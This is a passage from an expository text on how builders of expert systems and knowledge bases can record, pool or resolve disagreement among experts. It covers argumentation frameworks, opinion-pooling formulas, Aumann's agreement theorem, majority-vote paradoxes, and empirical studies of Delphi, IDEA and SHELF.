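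If editors deleted the misprint instead of marking it as deprecated, somebody would probably copy it from the same book again. The deprecated rank also separates mistakes from live disputes, which a plain list of opinions does not. But somebody still has to assign the ranks, and most users see only the preferred statement, so an editor who promotes one side of a real controversy has nearly settled it for them.

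### Which arguments can stand together

A knowledge base can also store the experts' arguments and record which ones undermine which. Cyc already reasons by gathering the arguments for and against a conclusion and comparing them. In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published a general theory of how to do this. His argumentation framework consists of a set of arguments and a list of attacks between them, and leaves out what the arguments are about.

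The guidelines that clashed over SGLT2 inhibitors, the diabetes drugs, provide a small example:

- A: Prescribe the drug, because the patient has chronic kidney disease.
- B: Don't prescribe it, because the patient has low blood pressure and the drug may lower it further.
- C: The blood pressure reading was wrong, because the cuff was faulty.
- D: The cuff was fine, because a second cuff gave the same reading.

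Suppose arguments A and B attack each other, C attacks B, and D attacks C. A set of arguments can be accepted together if no member attacks another and the set attacks every argument that attacks one of its members. Dung called such a set admissible. A preferred extension is an admissible set that is not contained in a larger admissible set.

With only A and B, there are two preferred extensions, {A} and {B}, so the experts are at a standoff. When somebody adds C, which attacks B and is not attacked itself, B has no defense and the only preferred extension is {A, C}. Adding D defeats C and restores the standoff, with {A, D} and {B, D} as the preferred extensions.

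A cautious user can accept only the grounded extension. A program finds it by starting with the arguments that nothing attacks, then adding the arguments they defend until there are none left to add. With all four arguments, the grounded extension is {D}, so the user can rely on the blood pressure reading but not on either recommendation.

This is more informative than a note that two guidelines disagree, because it shows that checking the cuff again won't help and that the physician has to weigh concerns about the kidneys against concerns about blood pressure. But the theory doesn't test whether an attack is sound. A poor argument survives if nobody has attacked it, and in the basic version a strong argument counts no more than a weak one. Somebody also has to write out the arguments and attacks, which is a lot of work for a large knowledge base.

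### When somebody needs one answer

One objection to all these methods is that someone still has to make a single decision, such as whether to give a patient a drug. Those who would keep the views separate reply that the disagreement may not affect the decision, and a sensitivity analysis, which repeats a calculation with different inputs, can show whether it does.

Suppose a town expects a possible flood to cause $50 million of damage. A high wall costs $8 million and would prevent all of it, while a low wall costs $3 million and would prevent 60%. Three experts put the chance of the flood at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Running the analysis once for each expert gives these expected costs, in millions of dollars:

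| | Chance of 0.1 | Chance of 0.2 | Chance of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wall | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Low wall | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| High wall | 8 | 8 | 8 |

No option is cheaper than the low wall under the two lower estimates. Under the highest, the low wall costs only $1 million more than the high wall. The council can therefore build the low wall without deciding which expert is right. It also learns that settling the question would save at most $1 million, so a study that costs more than that isn't worth commissioning.

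Averaging the three probabilities gives 0.2 and leads to the same low wall with less work, but with the separate results the council also learns how much it could lose by being wrong. If a low wall were impossible, the disagreement would affect the decision, because the high wall is worth building only if the chance of a flood is above 8/50, or 0.16, and the expert who said 0.1 would advise against it. The council would then have to choose, and building the wall would mean acting as if the chance were above 0.16. Recording the disagreement leaves that choice to the people responsible for the decision, who can still use a formula.

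Users may also choose whichever expert tells them what they want to hear. Reboh's method for Prospector offered some protection, because it drew on evaluations of performance as well as the program's explanations. A builder could also show each expert's calibration score beside the advice. Neither would stop a developer who wants permission to build on a flood plain from choosing the most favorable expert. When users have a stake in the answer, fixing a rule for combining the experts in advance, as in the classical model, is safer.

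Trice and Davis would object that storing several views doesn't address the cause of the disagreement. For example, a diner who reads that Kevin recommends white wine and Mary recommends rosé doesn't learn that the choice depends on the sauce. Mistakes can also pass for legitimate differences, because someone reading a table of results can't tell a misread question from an original opinion. The experts in the flame retardant study warned that some of them may have misunderstood the questions, and they wanted an "I don't know" option.

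This is a good reason to check for misunderstandings before recording anything and to store each expert's reasons with the answer. It doesn't justify averaging the answers, because an average includes the same mistakes and makes them harder to find. If the two wine rules stay separate, someone can still ask about the sauce later.

Finally, recording disagreements makes the knowledge base larger. A Bayesian network with two versions of each of 20 disputed tables has over a million possible combinations. The builder can avoid most of them by running each expert's tables as a complete set, though this doesn't work if the experts cover different parts of the subject.

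It also helps to keep separate versions only where the experts differ substantially. O'Leary tests for this by adding up each expert's probabilities from the lowest category to the highest and finding the largest gap between the two running totals. He suggests treating a gap of more than 0.1 as a conflict. Only four of the 13 pairs of distributions he took from Pathfinder exceeded that threshold. A builder could average the other nine pairs and store both versions of those four, or of fewer if a sensitivity analysis showed that some of the conflicts never change a diagnosis.

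## Whether experts' conclusions can be combined without their reasons

Two specialists each tell a builder that a patient has an 80% chance of having a certain disease. Before any tests, both would have said 50%. If they read the same test result, the builder should store 80%, because the second report adds no evidence. If each ran a separate test, the right figure is higher. Going from 50% to 80% means going from odds of 1 to 1 to odds of 4 to 1, so each test multiplied the odds by 4. Two independent tests multiply them by 16, and odds of 16 to 1 are a probability of 94%. (The tests are independent if, once we know whether the patient has the disease, one result tells us nothing about the other.)

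The starting point matters too. With independent tests, the builder multiplies the two experts' odds and divides by the odds they started from.

| What the experts saw | Chance before the tests | Chance the builder should store |
|---|---|---|
| The same test | Any | 80% |
| Separate tests | 50% | 94% |
| Separate tests | 70% | 87% |
| Separate tests | 80% | 80% |
| Separate tests | 90% | 64% |

In the last row, both tests were evidence against the disease. Each specialist saw one test and lowered their probability from 90% to 80%, so a builder who has heard from both specialists should go below 80%.

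The two opinions are the same in every row, so no formula that uses only the opinions can be right every time. In this case, the builder doesn't need the specialists' full reasoning, only what each believed before seeing the evidence and whether their evidence overlapped.

### How much of the evidence is shared

Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, base the choice of formula on what the experts know. If the experts all have the same information and differ only in how they interpret it, a logarithmic pool is defensible, and it leaves two opinions of 80% at 80%. If each expert's information is private, apart from a common starting point, the builder should multiply the opinions as in the table. They think the linear pool can be justified as a fair procedure, but not as a good use of the experts' information. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* is also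 critical, finding that averages of probability forecasts are under-confident.

Most panels fall between these extremes. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, suggest handling partial overlap by raising each expert's odds to a power before multiplying. Suppose five experts start at 50% and each reach 80%. If the powers add up to 1, the result is a logarithmic pool, which stays at 80%. If every power is 1, the opinions count as five separate pieces of evidence, and the odds are 1,024 to 1. A builder who thinks the five opinions are worth about three independent ones can use a power of 3/5 for each, which gives 64 to 1, or 98%. But the builder can choose that power sensibly only by finding out what the experts have read and where they got their data.

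Experts with the same evidence can also make separate mistakes in using it. In an example by the philosopher David Christensen, a doctor calculates a drug dosage and is 97% confident in it. An equally qualified colleague independently reaches the same dosage and is 96% confident. Averaging would lower the doctor's confidence even though her colleague had confirmed her answer. Multiplying the odds raises it to about 99.9%, and Easwaran and colleagues agree with Christensen that it should rise. Both doctors may have used the same facts about the patient, but they did separate calculations. The answer of 80% for the specialists who shared a test therefore assumes that they doubted the test and not their own reading of it.

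Multiplying can also go badly wrong, but it works in an example from Pettigrew and Weisberg's *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024). Two people each toss the same coin 20 times in private, and both start out thinking every bias equally likely. If they report full probability distributions for the bias, multiplying them gives exactly the distribution that all 40 tosses support, without either person describing their tosses. If one gets 5 heads and the other gets 15, the multiplied distribution has one peak, at a fair coin, while the linear pool has two peaks, one on either side.

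This no longer works if the two people report only the chance that the next toss will be heads. Suppose each got 15 heads in 20 tosses and so reports 73%. All 40 tosses support 74%. Averaging the reports gives 73%, which is nearly right. Multiplying the odds gives 88%, which is too high because more tosses make us surer of the coin's bias without making the next toss more predictable.

Many of the numbers in a medical knowledge base are rates, such as the share of pneumonia patients who cough. If two physicians have each treated hundreds of these patients and both put the rate at 73%, multiplying their odds would give 88%, which would be a serious mistake. Averaging works well for such rates when the physicians have seen similar patients in similar numbers. Multiplying the odds suits a question about a single fact, such as whether a particular patient has pneumonia, when each physician has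 separate evidence about it.

A builder who trusts two experts completely would adopt either one's probability if it were the only one available. Pettigrew and Weisberg recount a result by Philip Dawid and colleagues showing that this policy conflicts with averaging the two probabilities when both are available, unless the builder is certain that the experts will never differ. If the probabilities are *q* and *r*, a builder who knows only *q* must expect the average of *q* and *r* to equal *q*, and so must expect *r* to equal *q* as well. The same holds with *q* and *r* exchanged. So the expected values of *qr*, *q*² and *r*² are all equal, which makes the expected value of (*q* − *r*)² zero. The builder can avoid the conflict by trusting neither expert completely, which is usually wise anyway.

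### When equals disagree

Philosophers have mostly asked how an expert should respond when another expert disagrees. Suppose two people have the same evidence, are equally good at judging it, and reach different conclusions. According to the equal-weight view, each should give the other's conclusion as much weight as their own.

Another of Christensen's examples makes this attractive. Two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic work out each person's share of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other $45. It would be odd for either to stay confident just because the answer was their own. Averaging would be odd too, since neither got $44. They should treat the two answers as about equally likely and redo the calculation.

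Adam Elga, who defends the equal-weight view, argues that its rivals let people become confident of their own superiority too easily. Suppose two equally good judges of horse races often pick different winners. If one of them could reasonably be 70% confident of being right in each disagreement, she would expect to have been right in about 70 of 100 disagreements. She could then conclude that she was the better judge without learning who won any of the races. This is a strong argument against favoring an opinion merely because it is one's own.

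In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly defends a total-evidence view, on which what people should believe depends on the original evidence as well as on what their peers concluded from it. He agrees that some disagreements call for giving both sides equal weight. If two equally reliable thermometers show 68 and 72 degrees, their owners have no reason to prefer either reading. But he denies that all disagreements between people are like this.

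Suppose a scan, read correctly, makes a fracture only 20% likely, but two radiologists misread it and say 60% and 80%. Splitting the difference gives 70%. On Kelly's view, the scan itself still counts as evidence, so their estimate should be closer to 20%. Defenders of equal weight can reply that neither radiologist knows who has misread the scan, so telling them to follow the evidence correctly doesn't help them. This is a good defence of the radiologists, but it doesn't make 70% a good number to store, because the scan supports only 20%.

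Kelly also describes two people who have the same evidence. One is 70% confident of a hypothesis, the other is slightly less confident, and each accepts that the other's opinion is reasonable. It is hard to see why either must change. Defenders of equal weight can answer that any body of evidence supports exactly one degree of confidence, so at least one of the two is mistaken. Kelly finds this implausible when confidence is measured so finely, and he is probably right, although the difference between storing 0.70 and 0.68 seldom matters to a builder.

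A more worrying objection is that the equal-weight view would make people suspend judgment on nearly everything that intelligent people dispute. Elga replies that in disputes about politics or rival theories, the two sides usually disagree about many connected questions, so each has grounds for not counting the other as an equal. In a panel of experts, however, this reasoning would let each school of thought dismiss the other. Weatherson also objects that the equal-weight view is itself a philosophical position that able philosophers dispute, so its supporters seem to have a reason to be less confident in it.

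Unlike the people in these examples, the builder holds none of the opinions in dispute. A builder who does not know which experts are more reliable and cannot examine the evidence has little reason to treat them unequally. But the builder can often have someone else read the scan, or ask the radiologists what they saw, and Kelly's argument is a good reason to do so when the answer matters.

Experts can be treated equally without averaging their probabilities, for example by multiplying their odds. Jehle and Fitelson, in *What Is the “Equal Weight View”?*, examine several mathematical versions of the view and find that the most obvious ones conflict with Bayesian updating. The order of averaging can also change the result. Easwaran and colleagues give the example of three people whose probabilities are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. If the first averages with the second and then with the third, she ends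 at 0.6. If she meets them in the other order, she ends at 0.525, while averaging all three at once gives 0.533. A builder who overwrites a stored number with a new average each time an expert is added has the same problem, and can avoid it by keeping the original answers.

### Aumann's theorem, and agreement that leaves out the answer

In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved that, under certain conditions, two people cannot "agree to disagree". His theorem has three main assumptions:

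- The two people start with the same probabilities.
- Each updates them correctly, by Bayes' theorem, on whatever private evidence he or she gets.
- Their resulting probabilities for the event are common knowledge, which means that both people know them, both know that both know them, and so on without end.

If all three hold, the two probabilities must be equal.

To prove this, suppose the first expert gives an event probability *p*, the second gives it probability *q*, and both numbers are common knowledge. Take all the situations that this common knowledge leaves open. The first expert's possible pieces of evidence divide these situations into groups, and the event has probability *p* in each group. Its probability across all the groups is an average of these values, so it is also *p*. The same argument with the second expert's evidence gives *q*. Since the experts started with the same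 probabilities, they must agree on the probability across all these situations, so *p* equals *q*.

Under the theorem, the experts' shared conclusion need not lie between their original opinions. The two specialists who had separate tests would both move from 80% to 94% once they heard each other's opinions, provided each knew that the other had started at 50% and run an independent test. An opinion can therefore carry a good deal of information about the evidence behind it.

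Real experts rarely satisfy Aumann's assumptions. Two scientists with different theories of low-dose radiation may have started from different probabilities, and either may suspect the other of reasoning badly. If they still disagree after fully exchanging opinions, at least one of the assumptions is false. That is useful for a builder to know, but it doesn't show which assumption failed or who is right.

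Agreement also doesn't mean that the experts have used all their evidence. Suppose a drug causes a rash in patients who have exactly one of two gene variants, A and B. Each variant occurs in half of all patients, independently of the other. One laboratory tests a patient for A and another tests for B. Whatever it finds, each laboratory has to report a 50% chance of a rash. The laboratories agree, and all three pooling formulas give 50%. If the laboratories had shared their test results, they would have known for certain whether the patient would get the rash.

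John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that people who meet Aumann's other conditions, and have a finite number of possible pieces of evidence, will reach agreement by repeatedly telling each other their probabilities. As the gene example shows, they won't necessarily reach the answer that their combined evidence supports.

A more detailed question can solve this problem. Suppose the patient has variant A but not B, and the builder asks each laboratory for the probabilities of all four combinations of the variants.

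| | Both variants | A only | B only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First laboratory, which found A | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Second laboratory, which did not find B | 0% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Linear pool | 25% | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| Logarithmic pool | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The logarithmic pool now correctly makes a rash certain, while the linear pool still puts its chance at 50%. *Support for geometric pooling* (geometric is another name for logarithmic) argues that the logarithmic pool is generally more compatible with Bayesian updating than the linear pool. But asking the more detailed question works here because the zeros in the table reveal the test results, which means the builder has collected the laboratories' reasons along with their conclusions.

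### What averaging did to Pathfinder's probabilities

Zeros are much less helpful when the experts contradict each other. Pathfinder's two pathologists conflicted on four of the 13 pairs of distributions for how many abnormal cells a slide would show, and the other nine pairs were very similar. O'Leary (1997), in *Validation of Computational Models Based on Multiple Heterogeneous Knowledge Sources*, found the same four conflicts using either correlation or running totals.

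The conflict over one disease is especially stark.

| Cells on the slide | First pathologist | Second pathologist | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 98% | 0% | 49% | 0% |
| Rare | 1.5% | 20% | 10.75% | 50% |
| Few | 0.5% | 60% | 30.25% | 50% |
| Many | 0% | 20% | 10% | 0% |

The first pathologist thinks that patients with this disease almost never have the cells, and the second thinks they always do. If the program averages their probabilities, it gives finding the cells a probability of about 50%. The logarithmic pool is arguably worse, because it rules out the outcome that the first pathologist considers almost certain and divides all the probability between two outcomes to which that pathologist gave 2% in total. For another disease, there is no outcome that both pathologists consider possible, so the logarithmic pool is undefined.

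The average is at least defensible for a single patient if the builder thinks each pathologist equally likely to be right, but it gives the wrong probability for several patients together. Among ten patients with the disease, there is an 82% chance that none will have the cells if the first pathologist is right, and no chance if the second is. A builder who gives the pathologists equal weight should therefore put the chance at 41%. A program that applies the averaged table to each patient separately raises 0.49 to the tenth power and gets less than one in a thousand, because it treats doubt about which pathologist is right as random variation between patients.

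Software can find these conflicts without any record of the pathologists' reasons, which is useful for any builder with thousands of probabilities to check, but it can't explain them. The table doesn't show whether one pathologist misread the question, had seen unusual patients or belonged to a different school, and only the pathologists could explain that. O'Leary recommends responding to a conflict by gathering more knowledge or letting users choose between the distributions.

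### Averages create links that no expert believes in

Suppose two patients take a new drug. One expert gives each patient a 0.9 chance of improving, another gives each a 0.1 chance, and both say the outcomes are independent. The average chance of improvement is 0.5 for each patient. The first expert's probability that both patients improve is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, the second's is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the average is 0.41. If the outcomes were independent under the averaged probabilities, the chance of both improving would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Averaging therefore makes the outcomes dependent, even though both experts consider them independent.

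Easwaran and colleagues count this against linear averaging. Carl Wagner replied to an earlier version of the objection, which concerned coin tosses, that one should obviously average the chance of heads for each coin first and then calculate the chances of different sequences. The same method gives 0.25 for the two patients. Easwaran and colleagues agree that this is sometimes the right thing to do, but object that the averaging formula gives no way to tell when. Multiplying the experts' probabilities for all four combinations of outcomes also gives 0.25. Multiplication preserves independence whenever both experts regard two whole questions as unrelated, however many possible answers each has. No sensible formula preserves every accidental case of independence, and Dietrich and List argue that independence is worth preserving only where it reflects causal structure.

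The objection to 0.41 fails if the experts disagree because one thinks the drug works and the other thinks it doesn't. If the first patient improves, that is strong evidence for the expert who thinks it works, and the second patient's chance should rise from 0.5 to 0.82. The two outcomes are linked for somebody who doesn't know which expert is right, so 0.41 is the better answer and the logarithmic pool removes a link that should be kept. The answer 0.25 would make more sense if the two events were a patient's recovery and a flood on another continent, and each expert's mistakes on one subject were unrelated to their mistakes on the other. To choose between these answers, the builder has to know whether both disagreements come from one underlying dispute.

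Builders of Bayesian networks make this choice whenever they average, often without noticing. Averaging the experts' tables one at a time keeps the independence shown in the diagram, while running each expert's complete network and averaging the results keeps the link between the variables. *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized* (Dietrich and List, 2014) develops the first approach by pooling the probabilities of basic events and using the results to constrain the probabilities of events that depend on them.

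A related difficulty is that giving experts more weight in their own fields can produce probabilities that add up to more than 1. Suppose a patient has exactly one of three diseases. A cardiologist gives heart disease a probability of 0.7, and a lung specialist gives lung disease 0.6. If the builder relies entirely on each specialist for his or her own field, these two probabilities already add up to 1.3. Dietrich and List explain that the problem is general. When there are more than two possibilities, a linear pool with the same weights for every event is the only kind of formula that keeps unanimous opinions unchanged and makes the pooled probability of each event depend solely on the experts' probabilities for that event.

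### Majority votes that contradict each other

Votes can produce contradictions. Suppose three physicians accept the rule that a patient should get penicillin if, and only if, the infection is bacterial and the patient isn't allergic to the drug. They vote on whether the infection is bacterial, whether the patient is allergic, and whether to give penicillin.

| | Is it bacterial? | Is the patient free of the allergy? | Prescribe penicillin? |
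|---|---|---|---|
| First physician | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second physician | Yes | No | No |
| Third physician | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each physician's answers are consistent. A builder who stored all three majority answers, along with the rule, would have a knowledge base that both recommends penicillin and advises against it. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma, and similar cases first puzzled courts with several judges.

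Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no cleverer voting rule can avoid the problem altogether. They considered procedures that

- accept any consistent set of answers from each expert,
- treat all the experts alike,
- decide every proposition in the same way, using only the experts' answers to that proposition, and
- always produce a complete and consistent set of answers.

When the propositions include two premises and a conclusion that requires both, no procedure meets all four conditions. If experts need not be treated equally, a procedure can meet the other three by copying one expert's answers. Dietrich and List note that, for yes-or-no questions, conditions like those that lead to the linear pool typically allow only rules that copy one expert. The builders who appointed a "knowledge czar" chose such a rule, and its results are consistent as long as the czar's answers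 are.

One way to defend pooling is to store probabilities instead of votes. If the physicians are certain of their answers, a linear pool gives each premise a probability of 2/3 and the conclusion 1/3. These probabilities are consistent, but they make the two premises dependent, since independent premises would both be true with probability 4/9. Storing probabilities works for a Bayesian network, but not for a rule base that stores only yes or no.

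The usual reply is to vote only on the premises and let the program derive the conclusion. In this case the physicians would accept both premises by majority, and the system would recommend penicillin although two of the three physicians oppose it. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the two have different objections and a majority rejects each objection.

Which method gives better advice depends on which mistakes matter. Suppose each physician is right about each premise 80% of the time, independently. When the patient should get penicillin, voting on the premises gives the right recommendation 80% of the time, and voting on the conclusion only 70%. When exactly one premise is false, so that the patient should not get penicillin, voting on the conclusion is slightly better, at 93% against 91%. A builder mainly worried about severe allergic reactions could reasonably prefer voting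 on the conclusion, or could refuse to settle the allergy question by a vote at all.

Voting on premises suits a rule base, which already derives its conclusions from premises. It removes the contradiction, but the builder has to ask the experts for their reasons and not only their conclusions. It also works only if the experts agree on how the premises lead to the conclusion. If a fourth physician would also withhold penicillin from patients with mild infections, the builder has to add that premise, or the vote will miss the objection.

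### Pooling within schools of thought

The remaining reply is to concede that some experts shouldn't be averaged with each other. The builder groups the experts by the theory or method they use, pools the answers within each group, and keeps the groups' results separate. This fits Keith's advice to average parameters but not models. It would keep Pathfinder's incompatible distributions apart if each pathologist belongs to a different group. It would also preserve the link between two patients who take the same drug, because each group's answers stay together from one question to the next.

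Grouping experts by school doesn't fix a faulty formula for combining conclusions within a group. Members of one school may still have overlapping evidence, and their majority votes can contradict each other just as they can in a mixed panel. Grouping also doesn't produce a single answer, so if somebody needs one, the builder must decide how much weight each school deserves.

How the builder groups the experts can matter more than the choice of formula. Suppose eight experts from one school put a risk at 0.1 and two from another put it at 0.7. Averaging over the ten experts gives 0.22, while averaging over the two schools gives 0.4. The first figure makes sense if the eight reached their view separately, and the second if they all took it from the same textbook. But if the builder counts the larger school as two, the average over schools drops to 0.3, even though no expert has changed their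 estimate. The grouping should therefore depend on something the experts can confirm, such as which model they used, and the builder should settle it before looking at the answers.

A full interview about each expert's reasoning may be too expensive. A short form on which experts state where they started, what evidence moved their estimate and which model produced it would catch many of these failures at little cost. It would have distinguished the specialists who shared a test from those who didn't, and revealed the two gene results. It would not help with the radiologists who misread the same scan, because both would sincerely report the same good evidence, so somebody would have to look at the scan again to catch the mistake.

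## Whether discussion makes experts more accurate or only more alike

If two radiologists discuss a scan that both misread, one may notice the mistake. But a senior radiologist may talk a junior colleague out of a correct reading. In both cases they end up agreeing, so their agreement doesn't show whether the discussion made them more accurate.

The average of *n* experts has an expected squared error of *b*² + *σ*²/*n* when they share a bias *b* and their random errors, with variance *σ*², are independent. If discussion gives those errors a correlation *ρ*, this becomes

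*b*² + *σ*²[*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*]

With ten independent experts, and *b* and *σ* both 10, the expected squared error of their average is 110. If a discussion raises the correlation to 0.5 but also exposes a misunderstanding and cuts the bias to 5, the expected squared error falls to 80. If the correlation rises to 0.5 and the bias stays at 10, the error rises to 155. The variance among the experts' answers halves in both cases, so an observer would need questions with known answers to tell whether the discussion had made the experts more accurate.

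### Delphi against averages and meetings

Delphi, in which anonymous experts revise their answers over several rounds, has been tested this way more often than any other procedure. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, count 12 studies in which Delphi panels were more accurate than a plain average of separate answers, two in which they were less accurate, and two ties. Compared with ordinary meetings, Delphi panels were more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one, and tied in two, while in one other study the result depended on the task.

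The 12 wins are weaker than they look. Accuracy rose significantly over the rounds in only five, and two of those may describe the same data. Another five found that Delphi did better more often than not, or by a margin that could be due to chance. The last two found an advantage only under some conditions. In one of these, panels of computing staff and naval personnel became more accurate over the rounds on questions from their own field and less accurate on other questions.

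In the two cases where Delphi made panels less accurate, the decline was fairly clear. In one, the final average was worse than the same panel's first-round average on seven of eight questions. In the other, panels got worse on three of four questions.

Most participants in this research were students, and most received only the panel's average between rounds, not anyone's reasons. Rowe and Wright think the studies may therefore understate how much Delphi can help real experts. They are probably right, but the tally also provides little evidence about panels of specialists who read each other's arguments.

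Ordinary meetings are easy to beat, but Rowe and Wright's earlier review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), found no consistent evidence that Delphi outperforms other structured procedures. Its closest alternative is the nominal group technique, in which people write down estimates, discuss them face to face and then answer again in private. Of six comparisons, two favoured nominal groups, one favoured Delphi, and three found no notable difference.

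A later experiment by Andreas Graefe and Scott Armstrong assigned 227 people to unstructured meetings, nominal groups, Delphi groups or prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an answer is right. *Improving the Reliability of Judgements* (Wintle, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2022) reports that Delphi and nominal groups were more accurate than meetings and markets. Compared with the participants' initial estimates, Delphi reduced the mean absolute error by 3.6, nominal groups by 3.1 and markets by 3.05, but these reductions did not differ significantly. Traders see prices and typically share no arguments, so the similar reductions suggest that people can learn a fair amount from each other without hearing reasons.

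### IDEA before and after the discussion

The largest test of IDEA, the protocol in which people make private estimates before and after a discussion, comes from a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency started in 2011. In *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, Hanea, McBride and colleagues analyse the answers of 150 participants to 155 questions over four years. One question was whether Turkey would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Ocalan before April 2013. The participants worked remotely in groups of about ten.

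Hanea and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds the squared errors of the probabilities for "yes" and "no" and ranges from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst). Someone who gives an 80% chance to an event that happens scores 0.08. Most participants had better average scores after the discussion than before.

No group answered twice without a discussion, so the improvement may have come from thinking again, as Hanea and colleagues acknowledge. They did find that participants who posted more comments and shared or read more material scored better. But conscientious people probably both read more and forecast better, so this doesn't show that discussion helped.

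A less noticed result is that the correlation between answers within a group was effectively the same after discussion as before. The participants learned something without becoming noticeably more alike in their mistakes. They gave their final answers anonymously and had little status to protect. Hanea and colleagues leave open whether the same would happen among people who want to impress each other or keep information to themselves.

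Participants also became more confident after the discussion, giving narrower ranges, but those who took a more active part were not noticeably more confident than the rest. Hanea and colleagues suspect that seeing other people's ranges caused the increase. Across participants, confidence had no reliable relation to accuracy.

Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tried the protocol on 14 questions about future events on the Great Barrier Reef, including water temperatures and catches of coral trout. They randomly divided 76 participants into eight groups, which exchanged comments by email for ten days. Both individual and group judgments improved in the second round.

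Some of the comments revealed mistakes. One question was how many crown-of-thorns starfish surveyors would count per two-minute tow at a particular reef. One participant had answered 60. Another pointed out that the previous year's count was 0.05 and that a tenfold rise was unlikely. The next day the first participant admitted a mistake and changed the answer to 0.6. A third participant had misremembered where the reef was. The surveyors eventually counted 0.14 starfish per tow.

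If one of ten people answers 60 and nobody gives a negative number, the group's mean is at least 6, which is more than 40 times the true figure. The discussion removed that error. Hemming and colleagues combined the answers by taking means, but a median would also have removed most of the error with no extra effort. Part of the apparent benefit of discussion may therefore come from catching typing errors and slips.

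### SHELF against Cooke's method

SHELF ends with a distribution that the experts agree on, while Cooke's classical model weights each expert's separate distribution by that expert's score on test questions. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) compared the two methods using the same experts and questions. Three consultants who specialized in motor neurone disease answered ten questions with known answers, first alone and then together in a SHELF meeting.

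| | Squared error of the median (lower is better) | Logarithmic score (lower is better) | Quadratic score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least accurate expert | 2,939.8 | 48.5 | 0.18 |
| Most accurate expert | 24.7 | 40.2 | 0.29 |
| Equal weights | 26.6 | 37.3 | 0.51 |
| Cooke's method | 14.7 | 36.3 | 0.50 |
| SHELF | 18.8 | 34.9 | 0.64 |

The last two scores are based on the whole distribution, and an expert does better on them by putting a lot of probability near the truth. SHELF did best on both, and Cooke's method had the most accurate medians. Three experts and ten questions are too few to conclude which method is better.

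The comparison also wasn't quite fair to Cooke's method. SHELF used the experts' second attempt at every question, while the other methods used their first attempt. Williams and colleagues tested Cooke's weights by leaving out one question at a time, which Cooke argues disadvantages performance weights.

The results on individual questions are more informative than the totals. The least accurate expert was far from the others only on the four questions that asked for a number of people per 100,000 instead of a percentage, and moved close to them after discussion. This expert had probably misunderstood the scale rather than held a different medical opinion. On two other questions, all three experts had guessed too high. In the meeting they thought harder about the period the question covered, and the group's median moved closer to the truth than any expert's original median. A weighted pool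 of their original answers could not have done that, because its median always lies within the range of the experts' medians.

The SHELF distributions were also narrower, but ten questions are too few to tell whether this reflects better information or false confidence from agreeing with colleagues.

As of their 2021 review of elicitation, Hanea and colleagues knew of no well-powered experiment that compared IDEA, SHELF and Cooke's method. They also knew of no study of how much the facilitator influences the group. This second gap matters because SHELF and the seismic panels depend heavily on the facilitator.

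### Reasons, answers and second thoughts

Experts who answer again after a discussion have had time to reconsider, seen other people's answers and heard their reasons. Researchers have to test each of these separately to find out which ones improve accuracy.

People can improve their estimates by reconsidering them alone. Wintle and colleagues describe an experiment by Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig, who asked people to think of reasons why their first guess might be wrong and then guess again. Averaging a person's two guesses improved accuracy by 4.1 percentage points, while averaging the guesses of two different people improved it by about 7 points. Asking one person twice therefore gave more than half the benefit of asking a second person. Researchers who test discussion without a control group that also answers twice will attribute all of this gain to discussion.

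Seeing others' answers without their reasons also helps. In a study by Ilan Yaniv and Shoham Choshen-Hillel, participants estimated the calories in 20 foods, saw five other people's estimates and revised their own. Their average error fell 16%, from 91.2 to 76.2. But a builder can average the first-round answers with a formula instead of having the experts do it in their heads.

Rowe and Wright ran an experiment with three groups. One simply answered again, one saw the panel's averages, and one read other panelists' reasons without the averages. The group that read reasons improved the most. Its members changed their forecasts less readily than the others, but when they did, they tended to move towards the truth. The other two groups made larger changes, which tended not to make their forecasts more accurate.

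Showing experts only the panel's average may even make their answers less accurate. In earlier studies, people who answered again without seeing the average were at least as accurate as those who saw it. A project that can circulate only one thing between rounds should circulate the experts' reasons.

A newer experiment found less benefit from sharing reasons. In *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* (Bolger, Rowe and colleagues, 2023), 252 people answered ten yes-or-no questions about the near future. Each then read 6 to 18 other answers, with reasons, and could change their own. The researchers always made two thirds of those answers contradict the participant's, yet participants changed little more than one answer in ten at most. Changes for the better and for the worse were about equally common, and neither larger groups nor more varied arguments improved accuracy.

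This result seems to understate the value of written reasons, because on eight of the ten questions most participants were right at first, and the researchers then showed them a majority on the wrong side. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right at first, and five change in each direction. Then 17% of the wrong answers improve (5 of 30), while only 7% of the right answers get worse (5 of 70). If the changes had nothing to do with the truth, more answers should have got worse than better. The reasons therefore seem to have moved people somewhat towards the truth, an effect that the invented majorities cancelled out. In a real group, the majority would usually have been right on these questions.

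### Conformity, status and information nobody mentions

Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s are the classic evidence that people conform. He had participants judge a simple stimulus after several confederates had all given the same obviously wrong answer, and many participants went along with them at least some of the time. Participants in the study by Bolger and colleagues stuck to their answers against a two-to-one majority, so if anything they conformed too little. They answered alone on a screen, where nobody could think less of them for disagreeing.

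Bolger and Wright argue in *Improving the Delphi process*, drawing on research in social psychology, that some pressure towards consensus remains even in Delphi panels, where experts answer privately. For instance, a panelist who writes with great confidence may gain influence because others treat confidence as a sign of status, whether or not it reflects expertise.

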